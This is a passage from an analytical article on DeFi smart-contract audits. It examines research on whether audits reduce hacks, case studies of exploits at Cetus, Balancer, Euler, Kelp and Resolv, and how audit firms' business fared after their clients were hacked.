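In the last test, the researchers looked at which blockchains held each protocol's deposits. They sorted the blockchains into four groups and measured how common DAOs had been in each group before ChatGPT's release. They argued that protocols on blockchains where DAOs were common get more scrutiny from the community and so need a top-tier auditor less. Those protocols did hire fewer top-tier auditors, and the clients of such auditors again had fewer hacks and smaller losses. But 192 protocols would include only about eight hacks at the usual rate. Community scrutiny that can replace an auditor might also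 prevent hacks directly, in which case the test would understate what auditors contribute. Thieves may also prefer some blockchains to others, which could bias the result in either direction. Beyer traced 199 of his 218 incidents to Ethereum and BNB Chain.

### How large is an effect of −1.710?

The ChatGPT test gives top-tier audits a coefficient of −1.710 on whether a protocol suffered a hack. Because the outcome is either 0 or 1, a reader might take this as a fall in probability, but no probability can fall by 171 percentage points. The coefficient comes from a probit model, which gives each protocol a score *z* and converts it to a probability with the bell curve:

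*P*(hack) = Φ(*z*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A hack risk of 4 percent corresponds to a score of −1.75. Subtracting 1.71 gives −3.46, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.03 percent. Read literally, hiring a top-tier auditor would prevent over 99 percent of hacks.

That estimate is hard to believe. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited Poly Network before a hacker took more than $600 million from it in August 2021, and a code review can't stop a thief who has stolen a private key. The method also fits the question poorly, because it assumes that the auditor variable can take any value along a scale, whereas a protocol either hires a top-tier auditor or doesn't. The estimate may still have the right sign, but its size can't help a developer decide how much to pay for an audit.

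The finding on losses is weaker still. Landsman and colleagues describe it as significant in the ChatGPT test, but the estimate of −5.488 has a standard error of 5.145, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The repeat on 370 protocols and the blockchain test produced significant results for losses, but both have the weaknesses already described.

The researchers seem to have become more cautious about their findings. Lyandres's website lists the study, *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (first posted in 2024), as forthcoming in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*. In the updated abstract, they call the evidence descriptive. The abstract still reports no significant link between having an audit at launch and later breaches or losses, but it no longer mentions a lower risk for clients of top-tier auditors. Abstracts are short, so the omission is not a retraction.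 But this was the study's most favorable result for auditors, and the researchers would probably have kept it in the abstract if they still had much confidence in it.

### More recent hacks

The study's record of hacks ends in June 2025. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) counts 67 incidents from April to June 2026, with losses of about $764 million. According to Hacken, a prior audit and the other signs of trust that the market has long relied on failed to predict which projects would be exploited. Testing that claim requires hack rates for both audited and unaudited projects, which can't be calculated from a list of victims alone.

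Hacken has a commercial reason to make this claim, though it may seem surprisingly frank for a firm that sells audits. The firm also sells monitoring that continues after launch, and its report urges projects to prove that they are safe today as well as at their last review.

Hacken's breakdown by cause is more useful. Flaws in smart contracts caused 44 of the 67 incidents but only about 11 percent of the losses. Stolen keys and other operational failures caused 21 incidents and 88 percent of the losses. If audits halved the number of contract exploits and did nothing about the rest, total incidents would fall by a third and losses by about 6 percent. Landsman and colleagues counted hacks of every kind, so their tests would understate how well audits protect the code.

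This explains only part of their result. A fall of a third would still exceed the 18 percent that the matched comparison allows. Either audits prevented fewer than half of the contract exploits, or the audited protocols in the matched pairs were riskier than their partners in ways nobody recorded. The mix of causes in one quarter of 2026 is only a rough guide to 2020 through 2025, and contract flaws may well be more common in newly launched protocols, which would make the gap harder to explain.

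Losses are an even noisier measure than hacks. Two thefts that Hacken attributes to North Korea made up 75% of the quarter's total losses. In the main study, the average loss across all protocols was about $1 million, with a standard deviation of $16 million, so a few very large thefts could determine the result.

### What an average effect near zero could conceal

Auditors do find serious flaws. Beyer counted 1,439 critical and 2,659 high-severity findings in the public reports of 22 firms between January 2022 and March 2026. The auditors assigned these severity ratings themselves, and many of the flaws might never have led to a theft, but at least some of them very likely mattered.

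Removing many flaws may still not be enough, because a thief needs only one. Suppose some code contains *n* flaws that a thief could use, and an auditor finds each of them with probability *q*, independently of the others. If the developers fix everything the auditor finds, the chance that no usable flaw remains is *q*ⁿ. For an auditor who finds 80 percent of flaws, this gives:

| Usable flaws before the audit | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
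|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 49% |
| 10 | 2 | 89% |
| 20 | 4 | 99% |

The auditor is equally good in every row, but the audit makes a large difference to code with one flaw and almost none to code with twenty. On this model, a team with sloppy code will probably still launch with a flaw, even if its auditor is excellent.

The model assumes a thief who will find any remaining flaw. That is plausible for a protocol with $100 million in deposits, but much less so for one with $50,000. If thieves instead find flaws mostly by luck, and each flaw carries the same small risk, an audit that removes 80 percent of the flaws also removes about 80 percent of the risk. The matched comparison should then have shown a clear benefit. So the result is easier to reconcile with good audits if thieves search hard for whatever flaws remain.

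Audits may also make a protocol a bigger target. Audited protocols tend to attract more deposits, and a thief has more reason to study a contract that holds more money. An audit could therefore lower the risk of a hack at any given level of deposits and still leave the protocol's overall risk unchanged. Landsman and colleagues adjusted for deposits on the first day after launch, but not for deposits that arrived over the following months.

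Finally, incomplete records may understate the benefit of audits. Some projects, especially small ones, keep their audits private, so researchers would count them as unaudited even if the audits had made them safer. A theft from a tiny protocol with no audit and few users may also never reach a public database, which would make the unaudited group look safer than it was.

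## Why are audited protocols still exploited?

An audited protocol can still lose its users' money for four main reasons. The auditor may miss a flaw in code it reviewed. The developers may add or change code between reviews. A thief may steal a key or abuse a setting that no auditor was hired to examine. The client itself may be dishonest, as Merlin's insiders were. Several of the largest thefts had more than one of these causes, so it is necessary to check in each case which auditor, if any, was hired to review the part that failed.

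### Cetus: a safety check with the wrong limit

Cetus is an exchange on Sui, a blockchain that uses the programming language Move for its contracts. On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. Sui's network operators soon froze about $162 million of this, but the attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum.

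Users of Cetus choose what share of a token pool they want, and the contract calculates how many tokens they must deposit. One step of the calculation multiplies a number by 2⁶⁴, and the result has to fit into 256 binary digits. If the number is 2¹⁹² or larger, the result is too long and loses its leading digits. The developers wrote a check to reject such numbers, but they set the limit about 2⁶⁴ times too high, at 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹² instead of 2¹⁹².

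The mistake is easier to see in decimal, on a calculator that has room for eight digits and runs a program that multiplies by 100. Any input of 1,000,000 or more is too large, but the faulty check rejects only inputs above 99,000,000. For an input of 1,000,003, the right answer is 100,000,300, which has nine digits, so the calculator drops the first digit and shows 300.

The attacker asked for a share so large that the calculation overflowed in this way, so the contract charged only one unit of a token for it. The attacker then cashed in the share for real tokens. *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025), an analysis by Dedaub, another security firm, traces one transaction that made a profit of about 5.7 million SUI, the network's own currency.

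Three firms had audited Cetus: OtterSec, MoveBit and Zellic. In early 2023 OtterSec found a very similar flaw in a version of the code for another blockchain, Aptos, and the overflow check it recommended fixed the problem. A couple of months later the developers moved the code to Sui and introduced a mistake into that check. OtterSec and MoveBit audited the Sui version and didn't find the mistake. Zellic then spent four weeks on the code in March and April 2025. Its report, *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025), lists three informational findings and nothing more serious. The code was already running on Sui at the time, according to Zellic's *Assessment Results*, and the theft came six weeks after the report.

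It may be that none of these firms had agreed to review the faulty check. It was in a library, a set of shared functions that the main contract uses, and Dedaub thought the library might have been out of scope. But in a statement quoted in Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*, Cetus said that multiple rounds of audits had covered both its contracts and the open-source libraries they depended on. Cetus had a motive to say this, since it makes the company look less negligent. If Cetus is right, at least one auditor reviewed the check and missed the fault.

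Dedaub also suggested how experts could have overlooked the flaw. The code multiplied by shifting digits to the left, and Move doesn't stop a program when a left shift loses digits. But Sui handles 256-bit numbers natively, and Move does stop a program when an addition or multiplication produces a number that is too large, so a reviewer could easily assume that the same protection applied to the shift.

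### Balancer: four auditors with different scopes

On November 3, 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from another exchange, Balancer, by draining some of its older pools on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). *Balancer*, by the crypto-theft news site Rekt, gives a total of $128 million, which may include thefts from projects that had copied Balancer's code.

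The contract rounded numbers incorrectly. Some tokens in these pools were claims on another asset and were worth slightly more than one unit of it, so the contract multiplied each amount by an exchange rate before calculating a price. Contracts calculate in whole numbers, and this one always dropped the fraction. At a rate of 1.058, a purchase of 17 units should have counted as 17.99, but the contract counted 17 and charged the buyer too little. Each unit is a billionth of a billionth of a token, so the error makes no difference to a normal trade. The developers wrote in a code comment that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal."

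The rounding loss was minimal until an attacker shrank the pools. Balancer let traders run a batch of trades and settle at the end, so the attacker could withdraw almost everything by temporarily using pool shares they didn't own. With so few units left, each fraction of a unit lost to rounding was worth about 5 percent of the amount traded. The attacker repeated the trick dozens of times in a single transaction.

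Four firms had audited Balancer: OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits, Certora and ABDK Consulting. Three of them have since explained what they reviewed.

| Auditor and date | Scope | Why the flaw survived |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February to March and August to September 2021 | Pools that didn't use exchange rates | The vulnerable pools were out of scope |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear Pools, a related type | Reported the rounding problem without a severity grade |
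| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The type of pool later robbed, without its math library | The library was out of scope |
| Certora, 2022 | Stable pools | Proved other properties of the code |

OpenZeppelin says in its defense that the developers added the vulnerable code after its audit, but dates given by Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the firm, complicate this. The dangerous combination first entered the code on July 16, 2021, five weeks before OpenZeppelin's second audit began, and the developers added it to another type of pool on September 1, in the middle of that audit. The pools that lost most of the money were the only ones added later, on September 20. The second audit covered changes to two other components, so OpenZeppelin had not agreed to review any of these pools, and its defense depends more on that than on when the code appeared.

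Trail of Bits came closest to preventing the theft. In October 2021 it reported the rounding behavior in Linear Pools, but gave it "undetermined severity" because it couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it there. It recommended thorough fuzz testing of every rounding direction. The firm now says the thieves used the same vulnerability four years later. In 2022 it reviewed the type of pool that was later robbed, but the review explicitly excluded the math library. The exclusion only partly excuses the firm, because Brener and colleagues trace the problem partly to how the pool contract itself applied exchange rates.

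In *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), Certora is more direct about its own part and describes the flaw as missed. It had proved that nobody could create pool shares without adding assets, but the proof used simplified versions of the math functions, which hid small rounding errors. Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw. One is that a trader who swaps one token for another and back should never end up with more than they started with. Certora had not written down that rule for these pools in 2022, so its proof didn't cover it.

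The Balancer exploit therefore happened partly because auditors missed a flaw in code they reviewed and partly because code was added that earlier reviews didn't cover. A user would have had to compare the scopes of more than a dozen reports to learn that no firm had fully checked the rounding in these pools.

### Euler: a small change to a large system

Euler was a lending platform where users deposited collateral and borrowed against it. If a user's debt exceeded their collateral, anyone could repay part of the debt and take the collateral at a discount. On March 13, 2023, an attacker used this mechanism to steal about $197 million. Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that deposits fell from $264 million to $10 million.

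In 2022, Euler's developers added a function that let users donate collateral to the protocol's reserves, but it didn't check whether donors could still cover their debts. The attacker took out a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction, and used it to build up a very large position with both collateral and debt. They then donated enough collateral to make their own account insolvent. A second contract they controlled bought the remaining collateral at a discount and withdrew it. Verma's *Euler Finance Exploit Analysis* reports that the attacker made $110 million in a single transaction.

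Rekt counts six auditors for Euler, but most had no stated connection with this function. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports that Omniscia said it had audited only Euler's link to Chainlink, a service that supplies prices. Sherlock had reviewed the change that added the function. It accepted responsibility for missing the vulnerability, and its cover scheme paid for a small part of the loss.

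An auditor reviewed the change that introduced Euler's flaw, even though Euler is the usual example of code that developers changed after an audit. The review covered only the change, which probably made the flaw harder to find. Veridise, another audit firm, points out that the new function can look reasonable on its own, and that the loss came from how it interacted with the rules for insolvent accounts. Veridise recommends listing every function that can alter a balance and confirming that each one checks solvency before it finishes. To do this, an auditor must review the whole system, which takes more work than reading one new function.

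### Kelp and Resolv: keys and settings

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have deposited to earn rewards. The token circulates on Ethereum and other blockchains. A contract on Ethereum holds rsETH in escrow to match the tokens on the other chains, and releases it when a message arrives from one of those chains. Outside verifiers confirm that these messages are genuine, and Kelp had set the number of required verifiers to one.

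On April 18, 2026, an attacker compromised that verifier, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth $292 million. The security firm Runtime Verification reports in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that the contract worked exactly as its developers had designed it, and that the verifier setting was outside the scope of Kelp's audits. The attacker could borrow real assets against the stolen tokens on other lending platforms before anyone could react.

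Runtime Verification sells formal modeling and recommends it here. A team lists everybody its system relies on and works out what happens if each of them fails. This would probably have exposed the problem, but so would making somebody responsible for checking the number of required verifiers, which would have taken much less work. That number was a single setting, and the escrow held over $1 billion. Earlier that month, thieves had taken $285 million from another protocol, Drift, after weeks of deceiving the people who approved its transactions.

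Resolv is harder to classify. It issued USR, a token meant to be worth one dollar. When a user deposited money, a service outside the blockchain decided how many tokens to issue and signed the request with a private key. On March 22, 2026, a thief used that key to create 80 million tokens for a deposit of $100,000 to $200,000, according to Halborn's *Explained* (2026). Resolv lost about $25 million.

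Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, citing the company's own investigation, reports that the break-in began outside the contract, with a password or similar credential stolen from a project where one of Resolv's contractors had previously worked. From there the thief reached Resolv's cloud account and the key. CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* also gives the stolen key as the root cause.

*Your Protocol Got Audited 18 Times. It still Got Hacked. Here's Why*, a newsletter article by secwithchris, says Resolv had passed 18 audits. The article doesn't list them, so the number is uncertain, but it is a useful example. If 18 auditors each had an even chance of finding a flaw, and their mistakes were independent, they would all miss it about once in 262,000 cases. But if the flaw were outside every auditor's scope, all 18 would miss it.

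However, part of Resolv's problem was in the contract. OAK Research's *The Resolv USR hack* calls the design the core issue, because the contract never compared the number of new tokens with the size of the deposit. Anyone with the key could create as many tokens as they liked. An auditor couldn't have predicted the theft of the key, but could have recommended a limit on what a stolen key could do. One may have done so, since Sherlock lists a private audit contest on Resolv's core code in November 2024 and doesn't publish the findings of such contests. Resolv was at fault if it ignored such a warning, but if no auditor gave one, at least some of them probably missed a weakness in code they had read.

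### What auditors find and what thieves use

Individual cases can't show how common each cause is. Beyer compared 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 audit firms with 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, which cost victims about $7.76 billion. The 105 audited victims lost about $4.3 billion, or 55 percent of that. He left out rug pulls, so these figures exclude thefts by dishonest clients, as at Merlin.

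| Category | Share of audit findings | Thefts | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in logic | 14.6% | 37 | 3.8% |
| Access control | 9.8% | 30 | 12.8% |
| Manipulated prices | 4.3% | 43 | 8.6% |
| Stolen private keys | Negligible | 45 | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | Negligible | 12 | 19.5% |

Stolen keys and deception caused 44 percent of the losses. Beyer's headline figure for what he calls "human-vector" attacks is 49.6 percent, which also includes attacks through outside suppliers and attacks on voting systems. These attacks hardly appear in audit reports, because an auditor who reads code doesn't see where the team keeps its keys or how it approves transactions.

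These shares depend heavily on a few thefts. Bybit, an exchange run by a company, lost over $1.4 billion in February 2025 when its staff approved a disguised transaction. Without Bybit, the human-vector share falls to about 38 percent. Beyer also seems to have left out the 2022 theft of $624 million from Ronin. He describes it as a theft of keys, which belongs in the human-vector group, but his human-vector total for that whole year is only $502 million. Adding Ronin to his figures raises the share for the full period to about 58 percent, so "about half" is a fair but imprecise summary.

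Most of the money was lost in ways that a code review doesn't cover, but human-vector attacks made up only 69 of the 218 thefts, or 32 percent. Manipulated prices, logic errors and access control failures together made up 110, just over half. Auditors look for all three, so a code review might have found these problems, although some access control failures begin outside the code.

The table also doesn't show that auditors look for the wrong things, because, as Beyer warns, the findings and the thefts are not samples of the same population. The findings come from code that developers could still fix before launch, while the thefts exploited whatever weaknesses remained, including at protocols with no audit. Roughly, the table shows that logic errors are common in audit reports but rarely cause losses. This could be because auditors are very good at finding them or because most of them are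 harmless.

Beyer, whose employer sells audits, argues that most thefts from audited protocols had causes outside the audited scope. His main evidence is a list of the twelve largest such thefts, nine of which he puts outside the scope of a normal audit. One of the nine is the $80 million theft from Fei and Rari, which he attributes to reentrancy, a well-known coding error that auditors routinely look for. It lets an attacker call a contract again before the contract has finished updating its records. The list also omits Cetus and Balancer, although both had audits and lost more than several of the protocols on it.

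Replacing the two smallest thefts with those two gives a different list of twelve. Four, from Cetus, Balancer, Euler and Nomad, came from flaws in contract code. Six came from stolen keys, stolen credentials or deception. The other two, from BNB Bridge and Beanstalk, could belong to either group, because the attackers exploited the systems for checking messages and counting votes. Scope is still the most common explanation, but the share of cases it clearly explains falls from three-quarters to half.

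Beyer also says that when a contract flaw directly caused an exploit, the vulnerable code differed from what auditors had reviewed. Sherlock's admission about Euler and Cetus's account of its audits both contradict this.

### How an audit ages

An audit report describes one version of the code on one date, and it becomes less reliable even if the auditors made no mistakes. The simplest reason is that developers keep changing the code. Ten days after OpenZeppelin's second audit ended, Balancer's developers added the pools that later lost most of the money. A team can pay for a review of each change, as Euler did, but the reviewer then sees only part of the system.

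The systems around a protocol change as well. When Euler lost its deposits, other projects that had put money into it lost out. Angle Protocol had over $17 million there and Balancer had $11.9 million. No review of Angle's own code would have found the flaw in Euler. Copying code also spreads flaws. Rekt counted 27 projects built on Balancer's code that had inherited the rounding error. The first copycat attack came 53 minutes after the original, because the attacker had published the necessary calculations on the blockchain.

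Safeguards can also expire. Balancer's team could pause its newest pools within minutes of the first alarm, but its ability to pause the previous version had expired. Those pools still held users' money, and the team could not stop the thefts from them.

Auditors also learn about new kinds of attack. Trail of Bits says that in 2021 the industry didn't regard rounding errors as a significant risk. Thieves then used one to empty Hundred Finance in 2023, and the same flaw turned up in several other protocols, including Sonne Finance in 2024. Trail of Bits rated Balancer's arithmetic "Moderate" in 2021, but it now rates any code without a thorough approach to rounding "Weak". The 2021 report still has the old rating, and a user who reads it today can't tell from it that the firm has changed its standard.

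This account is also convenient for Trail of Bits, because it makes the undetermined severity of its 2021 finding look like a limitation of the time. But the firm's behavior partly supports the account. It had already written a long appendix on rounding for Balancer in its first audit that year, and in 2023 it released a free tool for checking rounding directions. It understood the problem earlier than most, but still couldn't tell how serious this error was.

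### What cheaper AI changes

AI makes old code riskier by reducing the cost of searching it for flaws. Searching a contract is profitable for a thief, on average, if its deposits exceed *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of the search and *p* is the probability of finding a way to take all the deposits. If a specialist's time costs $50,000 and the chance of success is 5 percent, only contracts holding more than $1 million are worth searching. If AI reduces the cost to $2,000, the threshold falls to $40,000.

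These numbers are invented, but thefts in 2026 are consistent with the argument. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, an essay by the audit firm zkSecurity, cites the security company PeckShield's counts of 16 hacks in January, 15 in February and 20 in March. The count rose to around 40 in each of the next three months and to a record 50 in August, but August's losses were $136 million, about half of July's. Thieves seem to be robbing more protocols and taking less from each.

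The counts don't show that AI caused the increase. PeckShield may have become better at detecting small thefts, and definitions of an incident vary a lot. Hacken counted 67 incidents from April to June, while PeckShield's figures add up to about 120. But a rise this steep within a few months is hard to explain by better counting alone.

The evidence about old contracts is more specific, although it also comes mostly from zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditing tool. In June 2026 thieves twice robbed Aztec Connect, a service its developers had already retired, taking about $2.2 million each time. Thieves or rescuers also took funds from two systems whose developers had failed to complete a step in their cryptographic setup. Auditors usually leave this step out of scope, but zkSecurity says that an AI model finds the mistake immediately when given a very simple prompt. The essay doesn't establish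 that the attackers in these cases used AI, but it does show that some mistakes in live code are now trivial to find.

An old audit that led developers to fix a serious flaw is still useful, because the flaw is still gone. The firm's conclusion that most audits are "almost worthless" after three years, even if nobody has changed the code, is therefore too strong as a general rule. But an audit does become weaker evidence that the remaining code is safe, even if good auditors found nothing else in it. Inferring safety from their search assumes they looked at least as hard as a thief would, and thieves can now search much harder for the same money.

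Defenders can use the same tools. zkSecurity says its system found real vulnerabilities in cryptographic code from Cloudflare and others, in much less time than an ordinary audit would have. It also missed some that the firm's staff found later. Zellic introduced an automated auditor in September 2025, four months after the Cetus theft. It works on Solidity, the main language of Ethereum contracts, so it couldn't have checked Cetus's code, which was written in Move.

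Thieves and developers don't benefit equally, however. A thief can fail nine times out of ten and still profit. A developer has to sort real flaws from false alarms and then repair the code, and some old contracts can't be repaired or even paused. For those, a cheap new audit may be useful only as a warning to users to withdraw their money, provided it reaches them before a thief exploits the flaw.

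### Is scope a good defense?

Auditors are right that much of what goes wrong is outside the work they agreed to do. Blaming a code reviewer for Kelp's single verifier or for a credential stolen from one of Resolv's contractors would be unfair. Clients decide how much to spend and what to leave out, and the report often lists the exclusions. Trail of Bits listed Balancer's math library under the limits of its 2022 review. Brener and colleagues also point out that audits remove flaws, and say that OpenZeppelin alone has found more than 700 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities before launch.

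The defense is weaker when the problem was partly visible in the reviewed code. Resolv's contract let one key create unlimited tokens, and Merlin's let its owners empty the pool. An auditor may not be responsible for the key but can still explain plainly what its holder could do. Auditors can also influence the scope. If a client leaves out the math that a whole pool depends on, the firm can refuse the job, charge more for a complete review, or state the omission on the first page of its report.

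A badge shows none of these limits. A visitor who sees four auditors' logos on a website will naturally assume that four firms checked the same thing, but Balancer's auditors had examined different parts at different times. Even a team that commissioned its own audits can be too reassured by them. Cetus said after the theft that its audits and the wide use of its code "gave us a sense that we had done enough." Its developers had access to every report and knew exactly what they had paid for, whereas most depositors had much less information.

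## Did audit firms lose business after their clients were hacked?

Large audit firms seem to have lost some business after a client's hack, but only for a few months. The usual defense of letting protocols choose and pay their own auditors is that a careless auditor would ruin its reputation and lose customers. That threat is weak if customers soon come back or new ones don't care about old failures.

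### Market share after a hack

Landsman and colleagues followed the six large firms on their top-tier list, including CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken. They calculated each firm's monthly share of audits and tested whether it fell below the firm's usual level after hackers stole from one of its clients. They also adjusted for changes that affected all six firms in the same month.

| Time after the hack | Estimated change in market share | 95 percent confidence interval |
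|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −4.2 points | −8.1 to −0.3 |
| 6 months | +1.6 points | −1.7 to +4.9 |
| 12 months | −1.6 points | −6.2 to +3.0 |

The intervals come from the study's standard errors, adjusted for the small number of firms. Only the loss at three months is statistically significant. The six-month result is fairly good evidence of a recovery, since it makes a loss of more than two points unlikely. The twelve-month result is much less precise and is still compatible with a loss of six points. Weighting large protocols more heavily gave almost the same estimates.

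The researchers put a top-tier auditor's average share at 20 percent, so a drop of 4.2 points would be about a fifth of such a firm's audits. But six firms can't average 20 percent of the same market, because their shares would add up to 120 percent. The figure probably describes whichever three firms were largest at the time, since about half of all audited protocols in the study used one of those three, an average of about 17 percent each. For the smaller firms among the six, 4.2 points could be most of their business, so the estimate can't apply equally to all of them.

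A firm's share of audits also doesn't measure its share of revenue. At the prices Sherlock quotes, a firm that loses ten $5,000 token audits and wins one $150,000 job has a smaller share of audits but more income. In a growing market, a firm can gain clients while its share falls. Share of audits also excludes income from monitoring and other services.

The 264 observations come from only six firms followed for 44 months, and a firm's share in one month is usually close to its share in the next, so they provide less evidence than 264 independent observations would. The researchers used a standard correction for this, but it works poorly with so few firms and tends to make results look more certain than they are.

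Market shares add up to 100 percent, so any share one firm loses goes to its competitors. If a firm loses 3.5 points and the other five in the sample gain 0.7 points each, the gap between it and each of them grows by 4.2 points. The true loss could therefore be somewhat smaller than the estimate, but only if the customers moved to other firms in the sample.

Large auditors also had many clients that could be hacked. About 950 protocols in the study had a top-tier auditor, and at the average hack rate, about 38 of them would have been hacked within six months of launch. An auditor could easily have had a second client hacked before it recovered from the first hack, which makes the later results harder to interpret.

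The timing of the loss is also odd. If most protocols take over four months to launch after signing an audit contract, as Arbitrum's subsidized teams do, and if the study counts audits at launch, then most clients counted three months after a hack had chosen their auditor before it happened. A loss of reputation should then appear at around six months, when the estimate is positive. Alternatively, auditors may finish other work late because their staff are investigating the hack. Those clients would then launch later than planned, and the auditor's share would dip and rebound even if no customers left.

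The evidence that larger thefts do more damage to auditors is weak. Landsman and colleagues report that doubling the stolen amount is associated with an extra loss of 0.2 points. By that estimate, an auditor would lose only about 1.2 points more after a theft of $640 million than after one of $10 million. Even this estimate may be too high, because the calculation counts months without a hack as thefts of $0. It therefore partly measures the difference between a hack and no hack, which the researchers had already estimated.

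### Did users blame the auditor?

A hack can also hurt the auditor's other clients. In *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace*, Knechel, Maex and Park studied 28 breaches from April 2020 to June 2022, each costing at least $1 million. They compared deposits at other protocols the same auditor had recently reviewed, usually within the previous 180 days, with deposits at clients of other auditors. Within five to nine days of the breach, deposits at the first group had fallen by about 3 to 6 percentage points more.

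For a protocol with $10 million in deposits, this would mean $300,000 to $600,000 in withdrawals because of a hack of another protocol. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid an auditor with a bad record, even if their own code is sound.

The evidence from token prices is less clear. The hacked protocols' tokens fell by about 20 percent, but the tokens of the auditor's other clients showed no significant drop. Depositors may also have reacted to something other than the auditor's name. If the firm's clients run on the same blockchain or use similar code, a user could reasonably fear that the same attack would work again.

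In the week after a breach, Twitter mentions of the auditor rose by about 30 percent, although this result is only weakly significant. The auditors didn't post more than usual. Some of those mentions may have been useful publicity, because tokens gained more from an audit when the auditor was often mentioned. The researchers counted all mentions equally, whether they were praise or complaints.

### Where hacked protocols went next

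An audit firm loses business most directly when a hacked client hires another auditor. Landsman and colleagues studied this in 1,179 of the larger protocols. The table shows how a hack changed the odds of each move, compared with similar protocols that had not been hacked.

| Before the hack | Afterward | Odds multiplied by | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier auditor | Top-tier auditor | 1.1 | No |
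| Top-tier auditor | Smaller auditor | 1.3 | No |
| Smaller auditor | Top-tier auditor | 3.6 | Yes |
| Smaller auditor | Another smaller auditor | 1.6 | Weakly |
| No audit | Top-tier auditor | 4.9 | Yes |
| No audit | Smaller auditor | 0.5 | No |

Smaller firms clearly did worse than large ones. Their hacked clients tended to leave, mostly for a top-tier auditor, and hacked projects that had not been audited before also went to the big firms. The researchers say clients of smaller firms were 2.6 times as likely to move up as to move sideways, but they got this figure by dividing one regression coefficient by another, which doesn't give a ratio of probabilities. The odds in the table show only that a hack raised the odds of both moves, and raised the odds of moving up more.

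Clients of top-tier firms showed no clear tendency to leave after being hacked, perhaps because they had no higher tier to move to or didn't blame the auditor. But the estimates are imprecise, and the odds of moving to a smaller firm could have changed by anything from a one-third drop to a near tripling. The study also doesn't seem to distinguish clients that stayed with the same top-tier firm from those that moved to a top-tier competitor, so a hacked client that left Hacken for CertiK might not be counted as a loss for Hacken.

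One hacked client is a small part of a large auditor's business. CertiK has had thousands of customers, and most buy an audit for a particular launch or update. Its growth depends on new projects, which may know about a hack only from the news.

News of a very large theft can even increase demand for top-tier auditors. Landsman and colleagues studied protocols launched in the six months before and after six major hacks, including those of Poly Network and Euler. Relative to other protocols, those that used oracles became about 5 percentage points more likely to hire a top-tier auditor after the hacks and about 5 points less likely to hire a smaller one. According to the study, Poly Network's auditors were all top-tier. A theft from a top-tier firm's client may therefore have brought business to top-tier firms as a group, even if the firm involved lost some.

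The share of hacked protocols that set up a bug bounty within six months also rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, from around 10 percent. The rise occurred among clients of both large and small auditors, though the evidence is weaker for the large ones. A protocol can add a bounty and keep its auditor, so the auditor doesn't necessarily lose work.

### The Poly Network case

In August 2021 a hacker took over $600 million from Poly Network, a service that moves assets between blockchains, and later returned most of it. Landsman and colleagues compared how Poly Network's three auditors fared, using each firm's monthly share of newly launched protocols.

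| Auditor | Response to the hack | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| CertiK | Published a technical analysis within 48 hours | Fell from about 35% to 25%, then recovered |
| PeckShield | Tracked the stolen assets live on Twitter | Fell, partly recovered and settled at 5% to 10% |
| Hacken | Reassured clients privately and published no prominent report at first | Fell from 15–20% to below 5% |

The researchers argue that the firms' responses help explain the differences. CertiK's analysis made it look like an authority on the hack, and even the hacker credited it with uncovering important details. Hacken said little publicly and lost most of its market share. On this account, a firm can protect its business by explaining a failure quickly and well.

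This explanation is plausible, but three firms and one hack can't establish it. PeckShield responded at least as publicly as CertiK but never fully recovered, so publicity alone doesn't explain which firms recovered. The explanation works only if CertiK's response was also better in quality, and the researchers judged that after they knew which firm had recovered. A fairer test would rate auditors' responses to many hacks before anyone looked at their market shares.

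CertiK was also the largest of the three before the hack. A large firm can more easily spare several people to write an analysis in two days, and it has more salespeople, more former clients and a better-known name. CertiK's size could therefore explain both its fast response and its recovery.

Other events may also have mattered. Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist later became leading auditors too, so the older firms faced more competition. CertiK was raising a lot of money from investors, which it could spend on staff and advertising. Russia invaded Ukraine six months after the hack, which may have disrupted Hacken, an Estonia-based company with Ukrainian roots.

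The percentages probably reflect small numbers of protocols. The study covers an average of about 67 launches a month. If the months around the hack were typical, Hacken's share fell from 10–13 new protocols a month to about three. Losing one partner that regularly referred projects could explain much of the drop.

The researchers have softened this conclusion too. The abstract of the study's October 2025 version said that auditors suffer short-term losses "unless they engage in active crisis management." The updated abstract on Lyandres's website says only that the losses "may be mitigated" by it.

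The six firms together had no significant loss after a year, but one of them could still have lost most of its share for good. If Hacken lost its share this way because of the Poly Network hack, a single hack can do lasting damage to an auditor. We can't tell from this one case how often that happens.

### CertiK after 2022

CertiK has remained one of the best-known audit firms despite several public embarrassments. Investors valued it at $2 billion by early 2022, according to DL News' *CertiK plans IPO as firm works to regain trust after numerous blunders* (2026). Those investors included Sequoia, Goldman Sachs, Tiger Global and the crypto exchange Binance. The Arbix theft happened in January 2022, and the Merlin theft followed in 2023.

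In June 2024 CertiK got into a dispute with Kraken, an American crypto exchange, after CertiK employees found a flaw in the exchange and used it to take $3 million. CertiK called this a "whitehat" operation, meaning a security test with no intent to steal. Nick Percoco, Kraken's chief security officer, called it extortion. CertiK later apologized and blamed a rogue employee for related transactions through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto assets came from.

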